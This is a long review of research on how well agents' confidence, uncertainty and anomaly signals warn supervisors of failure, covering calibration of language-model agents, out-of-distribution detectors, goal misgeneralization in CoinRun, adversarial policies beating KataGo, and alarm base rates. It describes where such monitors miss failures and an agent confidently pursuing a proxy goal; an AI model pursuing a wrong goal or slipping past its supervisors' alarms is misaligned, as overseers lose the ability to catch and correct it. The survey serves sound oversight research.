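The correct product multiplies the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Those chances are hard to estimate late in a long task, because few runs get that far without an error. "Success" at a step also needs a definition. One option is to count a step as successful if the task can still succeed afterwards. This definition makes the product correct, but nobody can observe whether a step meets it while the agent is running.

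Lin and colleagues measured the size of the effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They prompted Qwen3.5-9B, without training it further, and ran it 512 times with a limit of 50 steps per run. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from the goal, according to a planning program. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49.0% chance of no errors, but the true figure was 62.2%. For 50 steps, the multiplied figure was 13.9% and the true figure was 27.4%. The multiplied figures were too low because errors clustered in the same runs.

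Overconfidence at individual steps has the opposite effect, making the overall estimate too high, and it can be a much larger problem. If an agent reports 98% confidence at every step but its true success rate is 95%, multiplying its reported confidences over twenty independent steps gives a 67% chance of success, when the true chance is 36%. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. Multiplying the model's confidences raised the calibration error from between 0.16 and 0.20 on single questions to between 0.36 and 0.53 on chains. In the one set of chains with a measurable correlation between errors, compounded overconfidence accounted for 0.468 of the overestimate and dependence between the questions for 0.048.

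In ALFWorld, the Qwen agent recovered the lost progress after its first error in 60% of runs, but only 10% of runs with an error succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this gap to the steps spent undoing the damage. At the first error, the agent's average stated confidence in its action was 86%.

### Errors that cancel in the average

At every step, the agents in these experiments also stated their chance of completing the whole task. The table shows the stated chance minus the actual success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence. The question-answering agents searched for information and had at most six steps.

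| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same questions | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents became more overconfident as they went on, though the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 steps. In the household tasks, successful runs finish early and failing ones continue toward the step limit, so an agent still working at step 45 is probably failing. The agents did not lower their forecasts nearly enough to reflect this. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but had about twice the calibration error, so a more capable agent isn't necessarily better calibrated.

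An average over all steps can hide the change. For Qwen2.5-32B, early underconfidence partly cancelled late overconfidence, and the overall calibration error was 0.125. A single correction fitted to all steps reduced this to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, so the corrected forecast could still mislead a supervisor late in a run.

The two kinds of stated confidence can also be wrong in opposite directions. Late in the household tasks, both models' estimates were too high for completing the task but too low for the current step being correct. Checking one therefore doesn't show that the other is reliable.

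In the household tasks, the agents' own forecasts also did a poor job of ranking successful runs above failed ones. Their AUROC was 0.533 for Qwen and 0.293 for Llama, compared with 0.755 and 0.768 for a forecast based only on the number of steps taken. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing because it tended to state higher chances of success in runs that failed. Recalibration reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but only by changing nearly every forecast to the average success rate, which left its AUROC at 0.498.

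### Calibrating a finished run

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method of Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimates the chance of success from the whole record of a run instead of multiplying confidences. The researchers did not train the agents, which used existing models such as GPT-4.1. They trained only a small separate model:

1. Record the probability of every token that the agent generates.
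2. Summarise these probabilities in 48 features. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, some how much it varies within a step, some the first and last steps, and others the length of the run.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which weights the features and converts the total into a probability, to past runs labelled as successes or failures.

A reduced version keeps only the most useful features. The table compares it with the agents' stated confidence. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HLE contains very hard questions from many fields.

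| | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Calibration error, reduced version | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| AUROC, reduced version | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

On HLE, calibration error fell by 95%, but AUROC rose by only 0.03. The method mostly improved the overall level of the forecasts there, and it remained poor at identifying which answers were wrong. AUROC rose more on the other two sets.

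Labelled runs are expensive, and with only 100 to 400 of them from SimpleQA, the simple model had lower and steadier errors than neural networks that take the probabilities directly as input. But the main tests used finished runs, so they measure whether to trust an answer, not whether to interrupt an agent that is still running. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

### Training confidence on the final result

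Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, does train the agent itself by reinforcement learning. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, states at each step its chance of eventually succeeding. The training method, GRPO, makes several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. Once an attempt ends, its result serves as the label for every step in it, with Y = 1 for success and Y = 0 for failure. The main reward for a stated confidence c is

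1 − (c − Y)²

This reward is highest, on average, when the agent states its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% earns an average of 0.79, while stating 90% earns 0.43. Other terms reward the correct format and discourage the agent from always stating extreme confidence or, in some versions, from always stating nearly the same number.

In one set of experiments, after the agent learned from recorded runs in three text environments, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 in the adventure game TextWorld and from 0.462 to 0.850 in the shopping simulation WebShop. But a forecast based only on the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799. After Hathidara removed the part of the stated confidence that could be predicted from step number and output length, the remainder still scored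 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811. The agent had therefore learned more than those two variables could account for, especially in WebShop.

Training also reversed the relationship between entropy and success. Before training, low token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. Training cut entropy to about a sixth of its earlier level, making the agent's output much more predictable. Afterwards, the AUROC of low entropy was 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in WebShop, so the agent tended to be more certain of its word choices in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. A supervisor would have to retest any entropy alarm set before this training.

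In the second set of experiments, the agent practised live in ALFWorld. Its calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the version of the reward, with no loss of task success. Rewarding only the format had no such effect. Much of the fall came from the agent learning that success was rare. Failed runs are longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error.

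Training also somewhat improved how well confidence ranked steps by their chance of success. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The improvement came mainly from identifying sooner which tasks were too hard. Hathidara found that early confidence distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task no better than before training, except in TextWorld, where it improved slightly over the first three steps.

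A forecast that identifies hard tasks helps a supervisor decide which ones to give to a person from the start, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to stop one attempt and begin another.

### Recalibration after conditions change

A correction fitted in one setting may fail in another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting their model on one set of questions and using it on another without further training. The table shows the reduced version. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts.

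| Fitted on, then used on | Calibration error | Same, if fitted on the new set | AUROC | Same, if fitted on the new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA, GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro, HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

Moving from MMLU-Pro to HLE made calibration much worse but preserved the ranking of the forecasts. Recalibration suits this case because only the level of the forecasts is wrong. Moving from SimpleQA to GPQA damaged both calibration and ranking, and recalibration would not restore the ranking. Fitting one model on seven sets of questions made it more robust. On the general-assistant test GAIA, which was not among the seven, its calibration error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a model fitted on GAIA itself, although its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 against 0.686.

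A little recent data can be enough to recalibrate value estimates if the change affects all states in a similar way. In a simulation by van der Laan and Kallus, the rewards changed after training to 2 plus 1.5 times their old values. Recalibrating with 100 recent steps reduced the squared error of the value estimates to 63% of its uncorrected level. This is close to the easiest case, because the change scales and shifts every state's value by the same rule. The conformal scaling in UNIQ divides disagreement by the same number everywhere, so it also cannot correct errors that differ from state to state.

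The oily floor is a harder case. Three steps from the dock, the corridor robot's network gives driving forward a value of −2.71 in both lanes. Suppose the robot keeps trying to drive forward on oil, and slipping toward the wall from the wall lane leaves it in place. The true values are then about −43 in the wall lane and −64 beside the drop. Any recalibration that uses only the old value must give both lanes the same new value, about −53 if the robot visits them equally often. That is far closer to the truth than −2.71, and a supervisor would learn from it that the corridor has become dangerous, but not which lane is safer. Distinguishing the lanes requires using the robot's position, which means learning a new value function instead of rescaling the old one.

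Recalibration also requires results from the new conditions. In the question-answering runs of Lin and colleagues, 25 labelled runs improved the stated forecast's calibration about three times in four, and 200 almost always did, but more labels did not improve its ranking. Wrong answers to trivia questions do little harm while these labels are being collected, but the corridor robot would fall in some of its first runs on oil.

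## Do the signals work when the environment changes?

Recalibration requires results from the new conditions, so somebody first has to notice that conditions have changed. They might be able to detect the change from the agent's own numbers, and an early experiment gave this idea some support.

### Policy entropy on unfamiliar levels

*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) proposed PEOC, a method that uses the entropy of an agent's action probabilities to detect situations it had not trained on. Training should lower the entropy in the states the agent visits, because acting well usually means not acting at random. If entropy stays high in all other states, a threshold can separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

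They tested PEOC on CoinRun, the platform game with a coin at the far right of each computer-generated level. They trained 40 agents with PPO, each on only four levels for 2.5 million steps, and kept the eight that reached the maximum score. For each of the eight, they mixed about 10,000 images from its training levels with about 10,000 from new levels and measured how well entropy distinguished the two sets. They also fitted three standard detectors to images from the training levels.

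| Detector | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 |
| Entropy of the fully trained policy | 0.63 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |

The best result came from a policy that had completed only 1 of its 150 updates. A working agent uses the fully trained policy, whose entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.76 across the eight agents, with a lower median than all three standard detectors. A supervisor could keep the early network as a separate alarm, but it would not measure the working agent's confidence.

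This result also undermines the reasoning behind the method. Entropy fell during training, so familiar and unfamiliar states should have been easiest to separate at the end. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general image features and later concentrates on those that help it earn reward, which may be less useful for detecting new situations.

The experiment measured whether levels were unfamiliar to the agent, not whether the agent failed at them. An agent may play an unfamiliar level well, and the researchers leave open how entropy behaves in a policy that can do so.

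### Faults that persist

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise how researchers had tested out-of-distribution detectors. Most tests added new random noise at every step or made one constant change, such as stronger gravity. Real faults often cause errors that are related over time. For example, a smudge on a camera lens distorts successive images in the same way.

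Their own tests use noise that depends on its previous value:

Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t

Y_t is the noise at step t, ε_t is a fresh random error, and φ sets how much of the previous step's noise carries over. With φ = 0, the noise at each step is unrelated to earlier noise, and with φ = 0.95, a large disturbance fades slowly. The agents trained with unrelated noise. Partway through each test run, the noise began to depend on its value either one or two steps earlier, while its overall level stayed the same.

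The leading detector at the time, PEDM, predicts the next state with an ensemble of networks and treats a large prediction error as a warning. Its average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected what the agent observed and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. On a pure noise signal it scored 0.51, barely better than guessing. The researchers' detector, DEXTER, calculates statistics over the last ten steps and looks for unusual combinations of them. It had the best score in 28 of the 30 tests on observations and states.

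In older tests with a pole-balancing task, DEXTER did worse than PEDM on severe changes, scoring 0.55 to 0.71 against PEDM's 0.90 to 1.00. On minor changes, DEXTER scored 0.72 to 0.76 and PEDM 0.59 to 0.82. A small persistent error may show up only over several steps, while a large one is visible in a single step.

Nasvytis and colleagues did not test policy entropy, so their results don't refute PEOC. But PEOC also scores each state separately, and its only test involved one kind of change.

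Later comparisons confirm that the best detector depends on the change. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar landing. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. The best sign of a stuck control was the lander entering states that had been rare in training. PEDM was best at detecting changed physics, but with a trade-off in how quickly it responded. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ensemble disagreement had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.59, compared with 0.69 to 0.87 for a forward model's prediction error. DEXTER scored 0.51 to 0.77, so its advantage over prediction error did not carry over to this comparison.

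Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment responds to actions. The corridor robot's faulty lane sensor is a sensory anomaly, and the oily floor is a semantic one. Some changes are neither, as when a pattern that held throughout training stops holding even though the agent's observations are accurate and the physics is unchanged.

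### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such a change in CoinRun. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that learned "go right" scored as well as one that learned "get the coin". When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully.

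Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It requires training varied enough to teach general skills, and a substitute goal that is correlated with the reward during training but not afterwards. The substitute can be a color rather than a place. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

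The formal definition compares two explanations of a run. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal, and the other is that it was following an arbitrary rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low and, on average,

p(run | pursuing a goal) > p(run | following an arbitrary rule)

In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal both to a policy that found the goal wherever it was and to one that went to the goal's old location. It gave 7% to a policy that got stuck. A high probability therefore doesn't show that the agent is pursuing the right goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this problem by measuring how well a policy achieves the suspected substitute goal, but this requires guessing that goal first.

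The CoinRun agent's value estimates gave no warning either. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's value peaked just before the wall. The policy and critic had apparently learned different wrong goals, with the policy aiming to go right and the critic valuing getting to the wall.

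Even the temporal-difference error, which measures surprise about value, could be tiny. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 9 to standing at the wall, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. In training, the agent would touch the coin there and the level would end. Now it receives no reward and stays at the wall, where the value is still 9. The error is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 9 = −0.09, which in size is less than 1% of the reward the agent missed.

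Varied training was much more effective. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. However, this requires the designer to know which pattern to break, and an alarm would be most useful when nobody knows the pattern.

### Asking for help at the wrong moment

Trinh and colleagues made the same change when they tested whether five confidence measures could trigger requests for help. Their expert, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, supplied one action per request. The researchers set the thresholds using values of each measure recorded on the training levels. For example, an agent that asks whenever its highest probability is among the lowest 20% of the training values asks on about 20% of steps. This let them compare methods at equal rates of asking, over 1,000 levels.

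Using any of the five measures to decide when to ask for help, the agent did better than with no help but worse than when it asked at random, probably because it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

Suppose a run lasts 200 steps, the agent passes the coin at step 40, and it asks an expert for help on 10% of steps. If it asks at random, it gets about four expert actions before the coin. If an alarm triggers the requests only at the wall, all 20 expert actions come after the coin. They can still be useful if the expert walks the agent back, which may be why the confidence measures do better than no help.

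Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent asked for help at the wall because the reward it expected had not come. A simpler explanation is that the situation was unfamiliar. In training, touching the coin ended the level, so the agent never spent time at the wall without a coin there. Its confidence may have dropped appropriately, but too late.

They also tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. It was barely better than the confidence measures on raw images and about as good as asking at random on the agent's internal features. With those features, its requests were spread throughout the level, much like random ones, and had no apparent connection with the coin.

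To find out how much better an alarm could be, the researchers trained two helper policies directly on the test levels, which a real supervisor usually couldn't do. Both did far better than asking for help at random, and better than the expert playing alone.

| Input to the helper policy | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
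| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The policy given the raw images learned to ask for help with the coin. The policy given the agent's features seemed to ignore the coin and ask for help near ledges, where many of the coins were. The researchers concluded from this that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. In training, the coin gave the agent no information beyond what it could get from the end of the level.

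This explanation is plausible, but "at all" may be too strong. The second helper policy might have ignored weak information about the coin because ledges were an easier cue. Training a classifier to find the coin from the agent's features would be a more direct test. Langosco and colleagues' own agent also missed the coin less often than they calculated an agent would if the coin were invisible, so at least that agent's behaviour seems to have depended slightly on the coin.

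A weak trace would still be a poor basis for an alarm. The explanation also fits Sedlmeier and colleagues' finding that entropy was better at detecting new levels before training had specialized the network for earning reward.

### Nineteen environments

The follow-up study tests whether CoinRun is a special case. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the published version, defines the problem as learning when to call an expert without having worked with one during training. The results below come from the preprint, in which Danesh and colleagues evaluated more than 2,600 helper policies on three grid puzzles, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm.

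Each request to the expert carries a penalty equal to a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, its average is 0.2, so at α = 0.5 the penalty is 0.1 points per request. The final score combines results at several values of α, so a method can't win by always calling the expert.

A designer has to choose the alarm threshold without seeing the new conditions. Danesh and colleagues simulate those conditions by letting an undertrained copy of the agent ask the normal agent for help in the training environment. In most environments, thresholds chosen this way worked almost as well as thresholds chosen with knowledge of the real test conditions, though CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. But they had excluded environments where they could not build a suitable undertrained agent, and they note that the method did poorly in many of those.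 The method also simulates a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal, so an agent that has learned to "go right" can still serve as the expert as long as the coin is on the right.

No method was consistently best, but confidence measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. In the moved-coin experiment, however, Deep SVDD did better than the confidence measures.

One reason may be that the environments changed in different ways. The benchmark's version of CoinRun moves the agent from easy levels to hard ones instead of moving the coin. An agent facing a jump it hasn't mastered may spread its probability across several actions. The agent that ran past the coin already had the skills it needed, so it had no such cause for uncertainty. Danesh and colleagues similarly suggest that simple measures are often enough when a change affects the agent's behaviour more than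 the look of the environment.

The benchmark may also have put Deep SVDD at a disadvantage. The researchers left its settings at their defaults. They took candidate thresholds for the confidence measures from percentiles, but spaced those for Deep SVDD evenly between its lowest and highest scores. If nearly all scores lie between 0 and 1 and one outlier scores 10, ten equal intervals put thresholds at 0, 1, 2 and so on, with none between 0 and 1 to separate most of the scores. The appendix also describes the agent calling the expert when its anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would be backwards but may only be a writing error.

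The 10 wins out of 19 are therefore decent evidence for trying a confidence measure first when tasks become harder, but only weak evidence against detectors of unfamiliar inputs in general. Random requests again did well, so a measure that beats Deep SVDD may not beat them.

In three environments, confidence measures or Deep SVDD performed nearly as well as helper policies trained on the test conditions. One was a grid puzzle with deadly lava, where the researchers think the danger makes confident moves easier to tell from hesitant ones. On the robot-arm tasks, no other method came close to the helper policies. In a packing task, the worst policy trained on the test conditions scored 0.83, while the best of the other methods scored 0.73.

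### A robot and displaced objects

A more encouraging case comes from robots that work from camera images and instructions. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, measure the uncertainty of a policy that turns random noise into a planned sequence of movements. At each stage of this process, the network calculates a direction in which to change the partly formed plan. If similar partial plans are converging on the same final one, the policy is fairly certain. The score is

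U = [(1 − τ)²/τ] × [d + (1 − τ) div v]

Here τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished plan, and d is how many numbers the plan contains. The divergence, div v, is negative when nearby partial plans are converging. For a plan with one number at τ = 0.5, a divergence of −1 gives an uncertainty of 0.25, and a divergence of −2 gives an uncertainty of 0 because all nearby partial plans lead to the same result.

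The researchers moved the objects in ten simulated tasks further and further from their usual positions. Average uncertainty rose with every increase in the shift, at every value of τ they checked. The success rate fell from 99.6% with no shift to 54.7%, 34.0% and 10.2% as the shift grew.

This is good evidence that the score responds to a visible change and to its severity. The comparison is between averages, so it doesn't show that the score can identify which runs will fail at a given shift. A supervisor would want that information at the shift where 34% of runs succeed.

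The robot probably did better than the CoinRun agent because it needed the objects' positions to do its job, while the coin's position was redundant. If grasping an object in training depends on seeing where it is, the network has to represent that position.

The new score also avoids some of the false alarms that occur when several actions are equally good. When the robot has to put two coffee pots on a stove, it can start with either one. The entropy of 20 sampled plans rises considerably on this task, but the new score rises only modestly because it measures the spread around the plan the robot has chosen. The new score is also faster to compute. Generating a plan takes 204 milliseconds with it, compared with 583 with the entropy of 20 samples and 68 without any uncertainty estimate.

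Detecting the change did little to help the robot cope with it. Ben-Ami and colleagues used the score to decide how much of a plan the robot should carry out before looking again and replanning. At the largest shift, success rose only from 10.2% to 11.7%. A supervisor could instead take over after the same warning, but the experiment did not test this.

### Confident losses at Go

An agent's opponent is part of its environment, so a new opponent can change the conditions the agent faces. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, learned by playing against itself. Its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of its chance of winning. KataGo uses both to search through possible continuations before each move.

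Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The first program got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. KataGo's move probabilities were wrong in these games, so they were a poor guide to whether its move was sound.

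After the researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule, a second program learned to lure KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million. Yet amateurs can beat both programs, because they exploit specific weaknesses in KataGo instead of playing well.

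Win rates alone don't show KataGo's estimated chance of winning at each move of these games. But KataGo searches for moves that lead to positions it rates highly, so it would have protected the ring if its estimates had reflected the danger in time. Riskiness calculated from those estimates would contain the same error. More search did not reliably correct it, because KataGo evaluates the extra positions with the same network.

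An attacker trained against an agent also tends to find the situations where such warning signs fail. KataGo avoids positions it correctly rates as bad when it can, so a successful attack has to lead through positions it rates too highly.

KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The May 2024 version had more training on attacks, but another retrained attacker beat it in 56% of games when it examined 65,536 positions per move. The lower win rates suggest that the added training made attacks harder, but it did not remove the weakness. A third attacker instead induced KataGo to give away two stones.

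### Which changes each signal can register

A warning signal can respond to a change only if the change affects the agent's inputs, the network's features preserve it, and the signal depends on those features. The oily floor does not affect the robot's inputs if its only input is its position. In the moved-coin example, the network's features seem not to have preserved the change. KataGo receives the whole board, so its input contained the danger, but its estimates did not reflect it.

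| Signal | Changes it can register | Changes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Harder tasks or displaced objects that make the policy waver | A moved goal that the policy ignores; positions where it confidently errs |
| Riskiness | Known dangers in recognisable new places | New dangers; familiar dangers in disguise |
| Disagreement between models | Visible changes that the models handle differently | Changes that all the models ignore, such as the slippery floor |
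| Surprise about the next state | Abrupt changes in physics, once they have had an effect | Small persistent faults; a moved goal that leaves the physics alone |
| Unfamiliarity of the input | New images or sensor readings | Changes that look familiar; details that its features leave out |

The entries for riskiness are inferred from how agents learn action values, because none of these experiments tested riskiness as an alarm under changed conditions. The signal in the last row can also raise false alarms, because a new background can look very unfamiliar without affecting the task.

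Combining signals can fill some of these gaps. For example, prediction error and DEXTER's ten-step statistics catch different faults, and Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both. But combining signals doesn't help when they all depend on features that omit the same detail. Catching the moved coin would require the raw images and some basis for giving a few gold pixels more weight than a new background.

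Some changes don't affect any of the agent's inputs. Suppose the corridor robot's owner now wants it to wait halfway along the corridor for a parcel. The floor, walls and physics are the same as before, so all five signals stay the same and the robot drives past the spot with high confidence. A temporal-difference error could reveal the new goal only if the robot still received rewards and somebody had updated them.

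## Warning early enough without too many false alarms

Even when a signal responds to the right change, a designer has to choose a threshold to turn it into an alarm. The alarm then has to come early enough, and someone or something has to be able to act on it. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the failure. Only part of it is useful, because the last chance to prevent a failure often comes before the failure itself. If the corridor robot needs two steps to stop and the alarm goes off one step before the edge, the alarm is correct but too late to prevent the failure.

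Lowering the threshold usually catches more failures and catches them sooner, but it also causes more false alarms. If failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones.

### The base-rate sum

Suppose one step in 1,000 comes just before a failure. An alarm goes off on 47% of those steps, as the A3C agent's log-probability gap did one step before its deaths in Beamrider, and on 5% of all other steps. In 100,000 steps, this gives:

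| | Just before a failure | Other steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 47 | 4,995 | 5,042 |
| No alarm | 53 | 94,905 | 94,958 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 47 of the 5,042 alarms are right, which is 0.93%, or one in 107. In general,

share of alarms that are right = bt / [bt + (1 − b)f]

where b is the share of steps that come before a failure, t is the share of those steps that the alarm catches, and f is the share of other steps on which it goes off. Catching every failure would raise the result only to about 2%. For half the alarms to be right, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it compares one bad step with one good step no matter how rare bad steps are.

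An alarm can be useful even if only one in 107 alarms comes before a failure. If a check always prevents the failure, checking flagged steps is worthwhile when a failure is worse than doing 107 checks. Among the steps without an alarm, one in 1,792 comes before a failure, so if a failure is worse than doing 1,792 checks, the supervisor should check every step and the alarm makes no difference. The alarm is useful between these limits. If a check takes ten seconds, this range covers failures as bad as losing between about 18 minutes and five hours of the supervisor's time. If a check prevents only half of failures, both limits double.

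Irreversible harm can easily exceed the upper limit. An agent that puts the wrong item in a shopping basket can take it out again, but a robot that goes over the edge may be destroyed. An alarm that misses 53% of such failures can't be the main protection. If people can recognise irreversible actions in advance, it may be better to require approval for all of them, whatever the signal shows. If one action in 500 is irreversible, this takes 200 checks in 100,000 steps, fewer than the 5,042 alarms.

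### Halfway through a task and at the end

If an agent can retry a task, even a warning at the end is useful. *Last Step Matters* compares early and late warnings for language-model agents that search the web to answer hard questions. Five models attempted each of 646 questions eight times. At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated entropy and similar measures from its token probabilities.

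At the end of a run, stated confidence distinguished failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

Mean confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. This gap can't be read directly as overconfidence, because the prompt was about the current step's chance of finding useful information, and a run can fail even if it includes a useful search. With two other prompts that were about the final answer instead, tested on one model, confidence also ranked runs poorly early on and much better at the end.

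The table shows what happens when low confidence triggers an alarm.

| Alarm if confidence is below | When | Failures caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Halfway | 62% | 68% |
| 90 | Halfway | 96% | 64% |
| 80 | End | 46% | 95% |
| 90 | End | 76% | 88% |

The halfway alarms were right far more often than one time in 107, mainly because about 62% of runs failed. An alarm that went off in every run would have been right about 62% of the time.

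The paper's explanation is that agents keep changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents abandoned a line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. An agent's confidence during a search it later abandons is a poor guide to whether its final answer will be correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last change of direction, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. For one model on BrowseComp, confidence became more informative after the last change even when easy, medium and hard questions were analyzed separately, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, the agent has also collected more evidence by then, which could explain some of it.

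The researchers also compared two ways of responding to low confidence. One makes the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence falls below 80 during a run. The other lets the run finish and, if the final confidence is below 90, starts again and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Starting again gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three question sets.

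Starting again works for web search tasks because searching changes almost nothing. An agent that runs commands on a computer can overwrite files, and a new attempt doesn't necessarily restore them. Confidence halfway through a run was a better warning on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, than on web search, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Agents also changed direction less often on TerminalBench, about twice per run. This fits the idea that early confidence is a better warning when actions have lasting effects, but the two kinds of task differ in many other ways.

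Combining five of the agent's own signals did not improve early warnings. In a small test, a second model did better by reading the run so far and looking for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the run, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence, but by the end confidence was better, at 0.93 against 0.81. Training agents to state their confidence more accurately, as Hathidara did, might also help.

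### A probe inside a robot policy

A robot can't undo dropping something fragile, so its supervisor needs a warning before the failure. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for such a warning in the internal activity of OpenVLA, a robot policy. OpenVLA learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, so it has no learned action values from which to calculate riskiness.

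Researchers ran the policy 100 times on five simulated tasks, then repeated the runs with a black rectangle covering part of the camera image. The success rate fell from 57% to 17%. They recorded the activations in one layer of the network at each step and used them to train a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish steps shortly before a failure from other steps.

| Signal | Change to the image | AUROC |
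|---|---|---|
| Action disagreement | Black rectangle | 0.496 |
| Probe | Black rectangle | 0.972 |
| Same probe, not refitted | Shifted camera image | 0.689 |

This study measures action disagreement by how much one policy's actions vary when the image moves slightly. The measure's failure is therefore not evidence against using disagreement between separately trained models.

The probe's score of 0.972 is less impressive than it looks because Mahato and Ren fitted and tested it on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it may partly have recognised familiar runs. They describe the result as separating past steps, not predicting new failures. The drop to 0.689 under another visual change supports that caution, but this score is still above chance, which suggests that the probe did more than detect the rectangle.

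The base rate matters here too. Averaged over all sensitivity levels, only about 35% of the steps the probe flagged fell within the 15 steps before a failure. On the shifted images, 6% did.

For a live alarm, the researchers set the threshold so that 5% of steps with unaltered images would cross it, and required two crossings in a row to trigger a warning. The probe still gave 3.32 warnings per run with these images, although warnings were active for only 2.6% of steps. Some warnings may have been justified, because the policy failed in 43 of its 100 original runs on unaltered images. But the researchers counted warnings in the same runs they used to set the threshold, so new runs could produce more.

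One result gives reason to doubt the failure records. The policy succeeded in all 100 runs from the same starting positions when the researchers altered the image's colours, and it is hard to see why that change would prevent 43 failures.

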